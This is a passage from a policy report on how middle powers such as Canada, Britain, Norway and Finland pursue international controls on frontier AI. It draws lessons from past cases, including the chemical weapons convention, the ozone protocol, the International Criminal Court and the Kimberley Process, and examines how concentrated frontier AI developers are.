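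**Canada** has paid for science more consistently than it has led diplomacy. Its institute spends part of its budget on academic research and helps fund the Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme for research on keeping AI under control. But when Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, it made little use of the position to advance frontier safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found the subject mostly absent from the leaders' meeting in Alberta, where the main AI statement was about prosperity. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI* describes a similar result in Montreal that December, where ministers agreed to speed up the use of AI by small firms.

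Canada was quiet that year even though it had the expertise, the chair and a reputation for this kind of diplomacy, which is evidence against treating niche diplomacy as a national trait. Mark Carney was prime minister at the time, and a year later he was one of the most active supporters of AI controls.

### Do Britain, France and India belong in the category?

Economically, all three belong with the other states that depend on American or Chinese AI models, but they look less typical in other ways. The Global Summitry Project groups Britain, France and Russia as "pivotal middle powers", meaning major powers of the twentieth century that no longer rank with the strongest. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* describes Britain as the world's third-largest AI market. Macron said at the G7 that France was one of the few countries outside the United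 States and China able to compete in frontier models, though he also said that it had to catch up within six to twelve months. If it does, France will no longer belong with the states that depend on American or Chinese models.

Whether Britain and India count as middle powers affects what other countries can learn from the summit record. They are unusually powerful for middle powers, and they are the only hosts in the main summit series to get both the United States and China to sign a declaration. But neither declaration required outside testing, and American policy changed between the two meetings. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the host's power from the effect of the declaration's content.

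The Bletchley summit may be weak evidence of what middle powers such as Norway or South Korea can do, because Britain had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, close intelligence ties with the United States and Google's main AI laboratory. Singapore's technical work and the Nordic appeal are better evidence of what skill and credibility can achieve without those assets.

### How Norway and Finland built the Call for Control

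The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September 2026 is the clearest example of catalytic diplomacy since Bletchley. According to Anews, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that worries expressed by AI company representatives had prompted it. The land mine campaign and other niche initiatives of the 1990s drew heavily on civil-society groups, whereas part of the alarm behind the Call came from the industry that the leaders behind it wanted to restrain.

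Støre recruited supporters partly by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Carney answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The answer came quickly partly because Canada and Norway had already worked together on AI. In March their ministers had signed a statement that covered trade, research, the use of AI in public services, and exploring frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle", according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). The Norwegian government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) presents the agreement mainly as a way to have more options in AI. That looks more like hedging than concern about catastrophe, but the agreement gave both governments a relationship they could also use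 to work on AI controls.

The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland makes three demands, each of a different group.

| Demand | Who has to act | What the signatories could do without Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators | Companies | Make testing a condition of sale in their own markets |
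| Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise in every region | Governments and regional organizations | Most of it, including reports of incidents on their own territory |
| Exploring an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | UN member states | Begin talks and pay for a first staff |

The original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, perhaps because another country had signed or because Finland was counted twice. The leaders left the appeal open to others, but in October Chatham House still described the group as 20 countries and the EU.

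Eight of those 20 countries belong to the European Union, and the others include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American leader signed at the start, and Sweden was the only Nordic country missing. Chatham House says the signatories are all "arguably" middle powers, though Iceland, with about 400,000 people, is a doubtful case.

None of the four countries that had hosted the main AI summits, Britain, South Korea, France and India, was an original signatory, and neither was Japan. Five of the ten members of the international network of institutes signed: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. The coalition was asking for independent evaluation, but it lacked most of the governments that know how to provide it, including Britain, whose institute has more experience of testing unreleased models than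 any other outside the United States.

France and Britain did not oppose the substance, and both soon presented their own plans. One likely reason is that governments gain more credit for leading an initiative than for joining one. Five of the six states that signed the Paris Call on 9 November had also signed the Nordic appeal, so France had recruited largely from an existing coalition. Overlapping appeals can reinforce a norm by repeating it, but they also let each leader announce something new without anyone taking responsibility for the previous text.

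The United States was openly hostile. The Irish Times reports that Donald Trump told the UN his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and later explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." China also stayed out, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". He objected to "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. Norway joined that group in May 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. This gives Chinese officials some reason to doubt Norway's neutrality between the two powers, which weakens its claim to meet one of Evans's conditions for credibility.

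Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* adds that the countries pressing hardest for controls mostly use AI rather than build it, and that many analysts expect little from a standards body without American and Chinese support. The leaders could answer that countries that use AI also bear its risks, and that an appeal could begin to persuade the absent governments. This defence would be reasonable if the appeal led to negotiations.

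Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the American government could already use existing law to hold developers liable. His criticism applies most to the European Commission, the only signatory that can fine developers of general-purpose models, and less to Norway or Kenya, which have no comparable power over them.

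### Handing the appeal to the G20

Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the appeal, but neither Norway nor Finland belongs to either group, so someone else would have to raise it there. The G7 is an unpromising choice for 2027, when the United States chairs it. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain chairs it that year.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN the day after the appeal that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He offered Britain as an "honest broker". ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles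 that each country then put into effect. On the same day he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, which may make the US government more willing to listen to him but does not help him look impartial to China.

Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, has now proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms for AI. The G20 established the Board at its London summit in 2009, with a small secretariat in Basel and members who review one another's rules. The G20 countries could carry out the financial standards because each had its own banks to regulate. If each G20 member also puts AI standards into effect at home, the result for frontier developers will depend almost entirely on the United States and China.

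Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- people can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in
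- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

These overlap with the Nordic appeal but are weaker on testing, since they do not require outside tests to be mandatory or to come before release. They also leave out the idea of a new UN institution. American and Chinese consent might require a softer text. Britain has at least made a practical offer. Burnham promised that the AI Security Institute would publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026 and share its expertise with other countries.

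Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarizes a Politico investigation, reports that a separate session on technology is unlikely in Miami and that British officials will promote the four ideas there in private. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, does not expect detailed talks until 2027. The negotiators' meetings from December to March usually settle what leaders will try to agree on, so Britain has only a few months to turn its guardrails into a draft.

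Britain's preparation has been thin so far. Enikos.gr reports that Burnham's team worked on the four principles over the weekend before the hearing. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. People inside the government describe a more patient, two-stage plan. It starts with technical standards that companies would largely supervise themselves, followed later by a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States or China would probably resist. The plan is realistic about the power of those two countries, but companies could satisfy the first stage without outside checks.

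Britain also has trouble meeting Evans's test of doing at home what one asks of others. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers can argue that a national law would have little effect on American companies, but a Chinese or Indian negotiator can reply that Britain is asking other countries to endorse standards it has not yet made binding on itself.

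### Why there are so few managers

Sorting the nine most active states by role gives a lopsided result.

| State | Started something | Built a coalition | Runs something permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Bletchley summit; G20 plan | Bletchley; co-host in Seoul | Partly: coordinates the institutes' network and houses the scientific report's secretariat |
| Japan | Hiroshima Process | Friends Group | Partly: works through the OECD |
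| Singapore | Research consensus | Brought American and Chinese researchers together | Partly: organizes joint tests |
| France | Paris Call | Paris summit | Not for frontier safety |
| Norway and Finland | Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | No |
| South Korea | No | Seoul summit | No |
| India | No | New Delhi summit | No |
| Canada | No | Helped gather support in 2026 | No, though it funds research |

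This supports the view that there are many catalysts and facilitators but few managers. The partial managers organize evidence, tests and reports, but none can establish whether a developer has kept a promise. Meanwhile, The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that China, a great power, founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on 29 July 2026.

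Politicians have good reasons to prefer launching initiatives to maintaining them. An appeal takes a few weeks of work and brings its sponsor immediate attention, while an office needs money every year and may bring credit only to somebody else. Carney's wider foreign policy also leans toward launching initiatives. The Global Summitry Project describes his "variable geometry" as overlapping coalitions built around shared interests rather than shared institutions. Such coalitions can form in ten minutes by text message, but they leave no office to follow up when the members move on to another subject.

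The Hiroshima Process had a reporting system with permanent OECD staff within two years. This suggests that three years is not too soon to expect managers, though supporters of these efforts could say that managers always come last and need more time. The summit series still has no secretariat. Finding an existing organization willing to do the work seems to matter more than waiting.

Money is not the main obstacle. Britain's institute costs about $80 million a year, so if the 20 countries in the September appeal split that equally, each would pay $4 million a year. They would have to commit the money for several years so that testers did not depend on the next host's enthusiasm. Britain's recent budget put £500 million into a package that covers not only frontier testing but also cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

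Staffing would be harder, because a manager would need people who can test the most capable models, and developers compete for the same people. It would also need staff from enough countries that China or India did not see it as a Western office. Its security would have to be good enough for companies to trust it with unreleased models.

To verify that a company had met the appeal's testing demand, the manager would have to confirm that the evaluator was independent, had adequate access and finished before the release date. It would also have to confirm that the company released the model the evaluator had tested. The company could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights before the test and again at release, and the two would differ if even one weight had changed. But the fingerprint would not cover the filters, instructions and tools around the weights, which developers update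 often and which can make a model safer or more dangerous.

All of these checks except incident reports need the developer's cooperation and, in practice, its home government's permission. Incident reports can come from the victims of an AI-enabled attack, who may be in Oslo, Ottawa or Nairobi. The governments behind the September appeal could require organizations on their territory to report such attacks, and could fund one small office to compare the reports. If a developer didn't disclose an incident, the victims' reports could then reveal it.

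## What do earlier middle-power initiatives show about when this diplomacy works?

Outside AI, middle powers have helped create a treaty with inspectors, an international court and a certification scheme for diamonds, though diplomats disagree about how much credit those countries deserve. In *The return of great power relations*, Geoff Raby, a former Australian ambassador to China, counts their work on land mines, chemical weapons and farm trade as real achievements. But he thinks middle powers have overstated their role, because they have mostly hosted meetings and drafted texts for bargains that great powers had already shaped.

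The five cases below differ in how the great powers behaved, how many companies were involved and what those companies stood to gain. For each, we ask whether the norm could work without the great powers, how concentrated the industry was, whether firms gained from a common rule, whether anyone could check compliance, and who ran the system afterwards.

### Australia brings in the chemical industry

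The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production or storage. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard and nerve gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, and news reports traced some of its chemicals and equipment to Western companies. McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* describes how Australia responded. In June 1985 it gathered 15 exporting states at its embassy in Brussels to coordinate their export controls. This "Australia Group" had no treaty or formal structure. Its members only agreed to restrict exports of the chemicals on a shared list. Buyers could still turn to new suppliers in Asia and Latin America, but they paid more and got less.

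A complete ban was harder because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Inspectors would have to enter ordinary factories, and companies worried about their trade secrets. Australia therefore invited governments and chemical companies from 66 states to Canberra in September 1989. Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke (1989), in *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, told the companies that a treaty with credible inspections would let them trade freely, but that without one honest traders would remain under suspicion. He could also point to trial inspections at Australian plants.

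The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers promised to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons, at a meeting that Libya and Syria boycotted. The promise was valuable, but it required little sacrifice from the companies. They had to accept inspections and some trade controls, but they didn't have to give up any product that mattered to their business.

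By early 1992 the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva had a draft of at least 220 pages, with a fifth of it still in brackets or footnotes. They discussed the disputed points one at a time, so nobody wanted to make a concession before seeing what others would offer. On 19 March Gareth Evans, the foreign minister who popularized niche diplomacy, presented a complete text that proposed compromises on all the disputes at once and postponed some procedural decisions. The chairman drew heavily on it for his own version, and 130 states signed the convention in January 1993.

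McCormack says the talks would not have finished in 1992 without Australia. That is plausible as a claim about timing, but the United States had supplied the draft that negotiators built on, and in 1990 it had agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Raby's criticism therefore fits the final text fairly well, but it fits the Canberra conference less well because no great power had brought the chemical industry into the talks on that scale.

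Australia had no chemical weapons and only a small chemical industry, so it had little to lose by taking up the issue. McCormack rejects the cynical view that this was why Australia chose it, but having little to lose may have helped, since nobody could suspect Australia of protecting its own stockpile. Norway and Finland have a similar advantage on frontier AI.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, now carries out the inspections. DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* reports that OPCW inspectors worked in Australia without exposing confidential information or unduly disturbing business. The convention has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, according to ASNO's *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.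 That does not account for undeclared weapons. Investigators found that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

### How ozone rules became good business

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC sprays from 1978, according to the Canadian educational group ACER. The four countries later worked with Finland and Switzerland as the Toronto Group, which wanted other countries to accept similar limits. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which would have let its companies increase output until their existing factories were full. In March 1985, 43 states met in Vienna and completed a general convention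 without controls on CFCs, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019).

The Toronto Group included the United States as well as middle powers. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) organized the talks and lists the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the group's Nordic members among the governments that paid for or hosted them. But Finland, Norway and Sweden had proposed international controls in 1983, before the United States was ready to support them.

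The decisive change came from the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, in an industry dominated by fewer than six big producers. DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade. But the American ban on CFC sprays had left it with spare capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for over ten years. It had already identified some possible substitutes, but they would cost five to ten times as much, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were available.

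A common rule would remove CFCs as a cheap competitor to their substitutes. A substitute priced five to ten times higher would bring in the same revenue from a fifth to a tenth of the sales. The substitutes would also cost more to make, but the chemistry was difficult enough to keep small rivals out, so producers could expect better profits. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

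Maxwell and Briscoe do not think profit alone explains the decision. British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont expected strict American rules if it did nothing. Its support was also limited. In a letter of 4 March 1988, quoted in the Greenpeace critique *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told senators that the science did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after a scientific panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses in the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The prospect of a new market made the company willing to accept a rule, but scientific evidence and the threat of regulation determined how strict a rule it would accept.

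Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies gained influence after 1987 because governments relied on them to judge how soon replacements would be ready. One drawback was that several companies expanded production of HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs but still harm it, and then lobbied against early limits on them. Electronics manufacturers that had bought CFCs switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether, without waiting for DuPont's replacement.

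The protocol first required members to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000 and set up a fund of up to $240 million to help poorer countries, with a quarter from the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The United Nations handbook on the protocol also covers production reporting, breaches, and controls on trade with non-members. The trade controls made staying out expensive. Members have since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The Toronto Group's latest successor, which focuses on cooling, held its first event in July 2025 with Ghana and Finland as co-chairs, according to the Climate & Clean Air Coalition's *Accra-Helsinki Group On Sustainable Cooling* (2025).

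### A court without the United States

The campaign for an International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, succeeded despite American opposition. About a dozen "like-minded" states led by Canada and Norway began it in the mid-1990s, and the group grew to 60, according to Earle Gray's *Canada leads in establishing International criminal court*. Canada chaired the group, gave money to the coalition of campaign organizations and paid into a UN fund that helped poorer countries attend the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Rome Majority Favors Strong International Court* (July 1998) found that large majorities of governments favoured an independent prosecutor and a court that the UN Security Council could not control.

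Damstra (2015), in *Canada's Court*, attributes Canada's success at the Rome conference partly to a loose mandate, which let its dozen or so delegates make their own decisions and cover many negotiations at once. Damstra relies mainly on the delegates' own accounts, which probably flatter them, but other evidence supports the general claim. Schabas (2000), in *Canadian Implementing Legislation for the Rome Statute*, notes that the Canadian diplomat Philippe Kirsch chaired the main committee and put together the final package of compromises. On 17 July, 120 states voted for the package, and seven, including the United States and China, voted against it.

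The Court could open without those two because it has jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory, even when the accused comes from a country that has not joined. Each new member therefore extended its jurisdiction. But the Court has no police and relies on governments to arrest suspects, so in practice it cannot bring many of the world's most powerful people to trial.

The United States has continued to oppose the Court. Congress restricted cooperation with it in 2002, and both Trump administrations sanctioned its officials. Some members have also lost enthusiasm. The Coalition for the ICC's *Annual ICC Assembly* (2016) records that South Africa, Burundi and The Gambia announced that year that they would leave. Of the three, only Burundi did so.

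Even Canada has become more cautious about the Court's jurisdiction over the crime of aggression, which means starting an illegal war. In July 2025 most of the states at a special meeting wanted to widen that jurisdiction. The ICC Assembly of States Parties (2025) records that Canada submitted a rival draft with France, Japan, New Zealand and Britain. Opinio Juris' *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada* (2025) blames this small group for stopping the change. Members agreed only to meet again in 2027 and 2029, according to Courthouse News' *ICC punts on shoring up 'crime of aggression' prosecution* (2025). A country that founds an institution may therefore later resist strengthening it, which is a reason to give the institution its own staff and budget at the start.

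### Farm exporters with something to withhold

In the 1980s the United States and the European Community subsidized their farmers heavily, which pushed down prices for everyone else. Australia gathered 14 farm-exporting countries in Cairns in 1986, just before the Uruguay Round of world trade talks. The members included Argentina, Canada and Thailand. Paul Morris, an Australian official, put their share of world agricultural exports at about 20% in 1999, when the group had 15 members. *Middle power leadership and coalition building* (Higgott and Cooper 1990) studies the group as an example of how weaker states can influence stronger ones by working together.

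In December 1988 the two main opponents were far apart, with the Americans demanding an end to all farm subsidies. The trade bulletin SUNS (1988) suggested that the Cairns Group could act as a go-between. Its Latin American members acted more forcefully at that month's meeting in Montreal, refusing to accept results on other subjects without progress on farming. Their refusal halted the talks for months. It worked because the round was a single package that needed everyone's consent, and the big economies wanted agreements on services and patents.

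*The Cairns Group*, a chapter in a history of Australian trade policy, calls the group a "conscience" that tried to stop the United States from giving in to Europe, as it had in two earlier rounds of trade talks. American and European negotiators settled the main terms between themselves at Blair House in Washington in November 1992. Raby's description fits this case best, because the Cairns Group kept farming on the agenda but the great powers decided how much would change.

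The result was the first general set of limits on farm subsidies and tariffs, which the new World Trade Organization could enforce through its disputes system. Australia expected to gain about $2.5 billion a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cairns Group Anticipates GATT's Agricultural Benefits*. But much protection survived, and *The Elusive Goal of Agricultural Trade Reform* cites an estimate that cutting farm support by a further 36% would benefit the world by around $34 billion a year.

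### A certificate for diamonds

Rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo sold rough diamonds to pay for their wars. The campaign group Global Witness exposed the trade in 1998, and South Africa hosted talks between governments, companies and campaigners in the mining town of Kimberley in 2000. De Beers then controlled roughly 80% of all rough diamonds, according to an estimate reported by Reuters Events, but it was losing market share. A media campaign and a UN report on Angola pushed it into the talks.

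Honest diamond sellers had a strong reason to want a common rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *Policing blood diamonds* points out that nobody can tell from a polished stone in a shop whether it funded a war. A boycott could therefore have ruined peaceful mines in Botswana along with the rebels' trade. Certificates could separate the peaceful mines' diamonds from the rebels' before the stones were cut.

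The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme began in January 2003. Each participating government certifies its rough-diamond exports as conflict-free and trades only with other participants. Smillie (2005), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, found the first six months very uneven but thought the system was then working, perhaps better than people had imagined. By the Kimberley Process's own count, its members account for about 99.8% of world rough-diamond production.

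The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme started, so it did not end them. Earlier UN sanctions and the publicity around the negotiations may have helped end them. Enforcement of the scheme has also been weak. Clive Wright, who led the British delegation, says the system relies on openness and on members reviewing one another. Global Policy Forum reports widespread fraud and smuggling from countries under embargo, such as Ivory Coast, and says participants were unable or unwilling to stop it.

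The definition of a conflict diamond causes a different problem. In *The Kimberley Process*, Global Witness objects that the definition covers only stones that rebels sell to fight legitimate governments. When Zimbabwean soldiers killed miners in the Marange diamond fields in 2008, the stones did not count as conflict diamonds because the soldiers worked for the government. Participants could not agree on a wider definition, partly because decisions need consensus. Global Witness left the scheme in 2011. Until 2024, a chair that rotated every year ran the scheme without a permanent secretariat.

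### The same skill with weaker results

All five of these initiatives ended in an agreement, which is why people still study them. Looking only at successes makes the sponsors' skill seem more powerful than it is. Suppose middle powers launch 100 campaigns and ten succeed, and that all ten successes and 60 of the 90 failures had skilled negotiators. Skill is necessary in this example but far from sufficient, because only 10 of the 70 skilled campaigns succeeded, or 14%, barely above the 10% for all campaigns.

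Efforts to set norms for government behaviour in cyberspace achieved less, even though capable sponsors used familiar methods. Small Wars Journal's *Bridging the Geopolitical Divide in Cyber Governance* (2025) describes three of these sponsors. The Netherlands hosted a world conference in 2015 and later launched a commission of experts. Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, helped revive a UN expert group that listed 11 voluntary norms in 2015. Singapore persuaded ASEAN to endorse the norms.

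The UN group then failed to agree in 2017, mainly over self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. Russia won support for a rival UN group, and the two ran in parallel until 2021. The article, by a Mexican diplomat, presents the three countries' work as evidence that middle powers can stabilize cyberspace, but it cites conferences, reports and training programmes rather than a fall in attacks. The great powers' intelligence services use the methods that the norms restrict, and attackers can often hide who they are. The effort has stalled but not collapsed, since UN members agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum.

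Bad timing may partly explain cyber diplomacy's difficulties, since the five agreements date from 1987 to 2003, when relations between the great powers were mostly better than they are now. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, from the same period, suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation. In 1996 India blocked the text in Geneva. Australia, which had rescued the chemical weapons talks four years earlier, took it to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted in favour. The treaty has still not come into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have not. It did strengthen an existing restraint, since for at least 25 years after 1998 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test.

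### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

| | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Criminal court | Farm trade | Diamonds | Cyber norms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the norm work without the great powers? | No; they held most of the stocks | No; the US was a leading producer | Partly; it covers crimes on members' territory | No; they paid the largest subsidies | Hardly; the US was the largest market | No | Only in part, for example on reporting incidents |
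| How concentrated was the industry? | Low | High; fewer than six major producers | No industry | Low | High among buyers, low among small mines | Mixed; governments are the main target | High; a few developers in two countries |
| Did firms gain from a common rule? | Yes; it cleared honest traders of suspicion | Yes, the large ones; it created a market for substitutes | Does not apply | Exporters did, subsidized farmers did not | Yes; it protected their reputation | Some did, but the rules were for governments | Unclear |
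| Could anyone check compliance? | Yes, for declared sites | Mostly, from production and trade data | Partly; investigators need governments' help | Mostly, from tariffs and budgets | Poorly | Poorly | Only as far as developers allow |
| Who ran it afterwards? | OPCW | Members' meetings, with a UN secretariat and a fund | The Court and its members | World Trade Organization | A yearly chair | UN groups | Nobody; each host runs its own summit |

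Of the earlier cases, the ozone negotiations dealt with the industry most like AI. A few large companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, the largest was American, and once it accepted a common rule, the others had less reason to resist. This suggests that a middle power should look for the AI developer with the most to gain from regulation rather than try to persuade all developers at once. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend the same strategy to environmental campaigners and call the result a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

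The cases differ because DuPont had a substitute to sell. It could replace CFCs with a different chemical for the same refrigerators, at a higher price, whereas a developer that tests its model for longer has the same model to sell later. Some customers may pay more for a well-tested model, but the rule would not create a new market for it as the CFC ban did for substitutes. CFCs were also easier to control, because officials could add up the tonnes that each country produced.

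The chemical weapons negotiations are the better precedent for inspection. Chemical companies had trade secrets to protect, as AI developers do, and Australia won them over partly by running trial inspections before asking anyone to accept a binding rule. The British and American testing agreements could give AI developers a similar trial. But an AI inspector might object to a company's main product, while chemical inspectors look for a banned side activity in a lawful business.

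The AI summits most resemble the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds. Both have a rotating host, include companies and campaigners, and have little power to punish anyone. But the Kimberley Process also has certificates that customs officers can check and a rule against trading diamonds with non-members. It also shows the risk of defining a problem too narrowly. If governments limit an AI norm to misuse by criminals and terrorists, they may leave out dangerous conduct by states and AI developers.

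The Cairns Group shows the importance of leverage. Middle powers have little leverage over a summit declaration, because it can go ahead without any particular country's signature. Some have more over the supply of AI hardware, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory in AI computers. Withholding these products would hurt their own companies and might provoke American retaliation, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe unless several of these countries acted together.

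If middle powers do negotiate a treaty, they will have to decide when it takes effect, and earlier treaties set different conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 ratifications and the Court needed any 60, so no single country could block either. The test-ban treaty gave each of 44 states a veto. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, but they had to come from members that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

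The UN panel puts the American share of computing power at 75%, so the United States could meet a similar two-thirds rule based on computing power without China, and no group of other states could meet it. A simple count of states, like the Court's, would let middle powers start sooner, but the treaty would then have to cover things they control themselves, such as which models companies may sell in their markets.

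## What changes when a norm's targets are a few companies?

When only a few companies can keep or break a norm, we learn little from counting the governments that support it. Companies also respond to different pressures than states do, such as lawsuits and the risk of losing staff. Their small number should make agreement easier, but only two of the five leading American developers, and none of the Chinese ones, signed the Paris Call of November 2026.

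### How concentrated is frontier AI?

The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. Lawmakers need a stable definition and have based theirs on the amount of computing used in training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York. By mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold, so that threshold does not single out the leaders.

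A strict list of target companies for 2026 has about nine names, with five American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and about four Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu). A July 2026 Business Standard column, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, calls China the only real competitor to the United States and says France's Mistral had recently lost a lot of ground.

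*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the two countries host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The UN panel's separate figures for the two countries add up to the same total. *Capability club* also reports that the two countries released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, against 13 from everywhere else, a share of 85%. This measure is older and looser, since few people would put 86 models at the frontier in one year. A stricter definition would probably raise the two countries' share.

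Governments listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), the Canadian copy of that year's Paris statement. But the main measures they announced, such as an incubator for public-interest AI, were unlikely to produce a rival to the leading developers.

### Sixty states or five companies

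Suppose that five companies train all the frontier models and that each releases four a year. The norm is independent testing before release.

| | 60 states without a developer sign, 5 companies refuse | 5 companies sign, no state does |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UN members in support | 31% | 0% |
| Frontier models tested each year | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20, if the companies keep their word |
| What could change the result | The states refuse to let companies sell untested models | A company breaks its promise, or a sixth developer appears |

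Models are tested only in the second case, even though, if we count states, the first norm looks close to its tipping point and the second looks like a complete failure.

States without developers can still matter if they enforce what they sign. Suppose the tests, including the delay they cause, would cost a company $1 billion a year. If it earns $4 billion in profit from the 60 states, and all 60 refuse untested models, the company will do better to accept the tests. If only one state refuses them, and the company earns just $100 million there, it will do better to leave that market. Even together, the 60 states could not use this threat against a model that the company keeps for its own staff.

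The companies' signatures are also less secure than they look, because a new chief executive can drop a voluntary promise. States where the companies operate or sell can make the promise harder to drop by making it a legal duty.

The Paris statement of February 2025 came close to the first case. Dozens of states signed, but the only AI company listed in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* is Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models. The statement contained no specific requests to developers, so their absence doesn't show what they thought about testing.

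### What takes the place of legitimacy, conformity and esteem?

Finnemore and Sikkink think states adopt a spreading norm because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Companies want versions of all three, but most of those versions involve money.

Just as a government needs its citizens to accept its rule, a company needs customers, and it needs governments to let it sell. Large customers such as banks can ask for test results before signing a contract, but an individual user cannot judge whether a chatbot could help someone design a virus.

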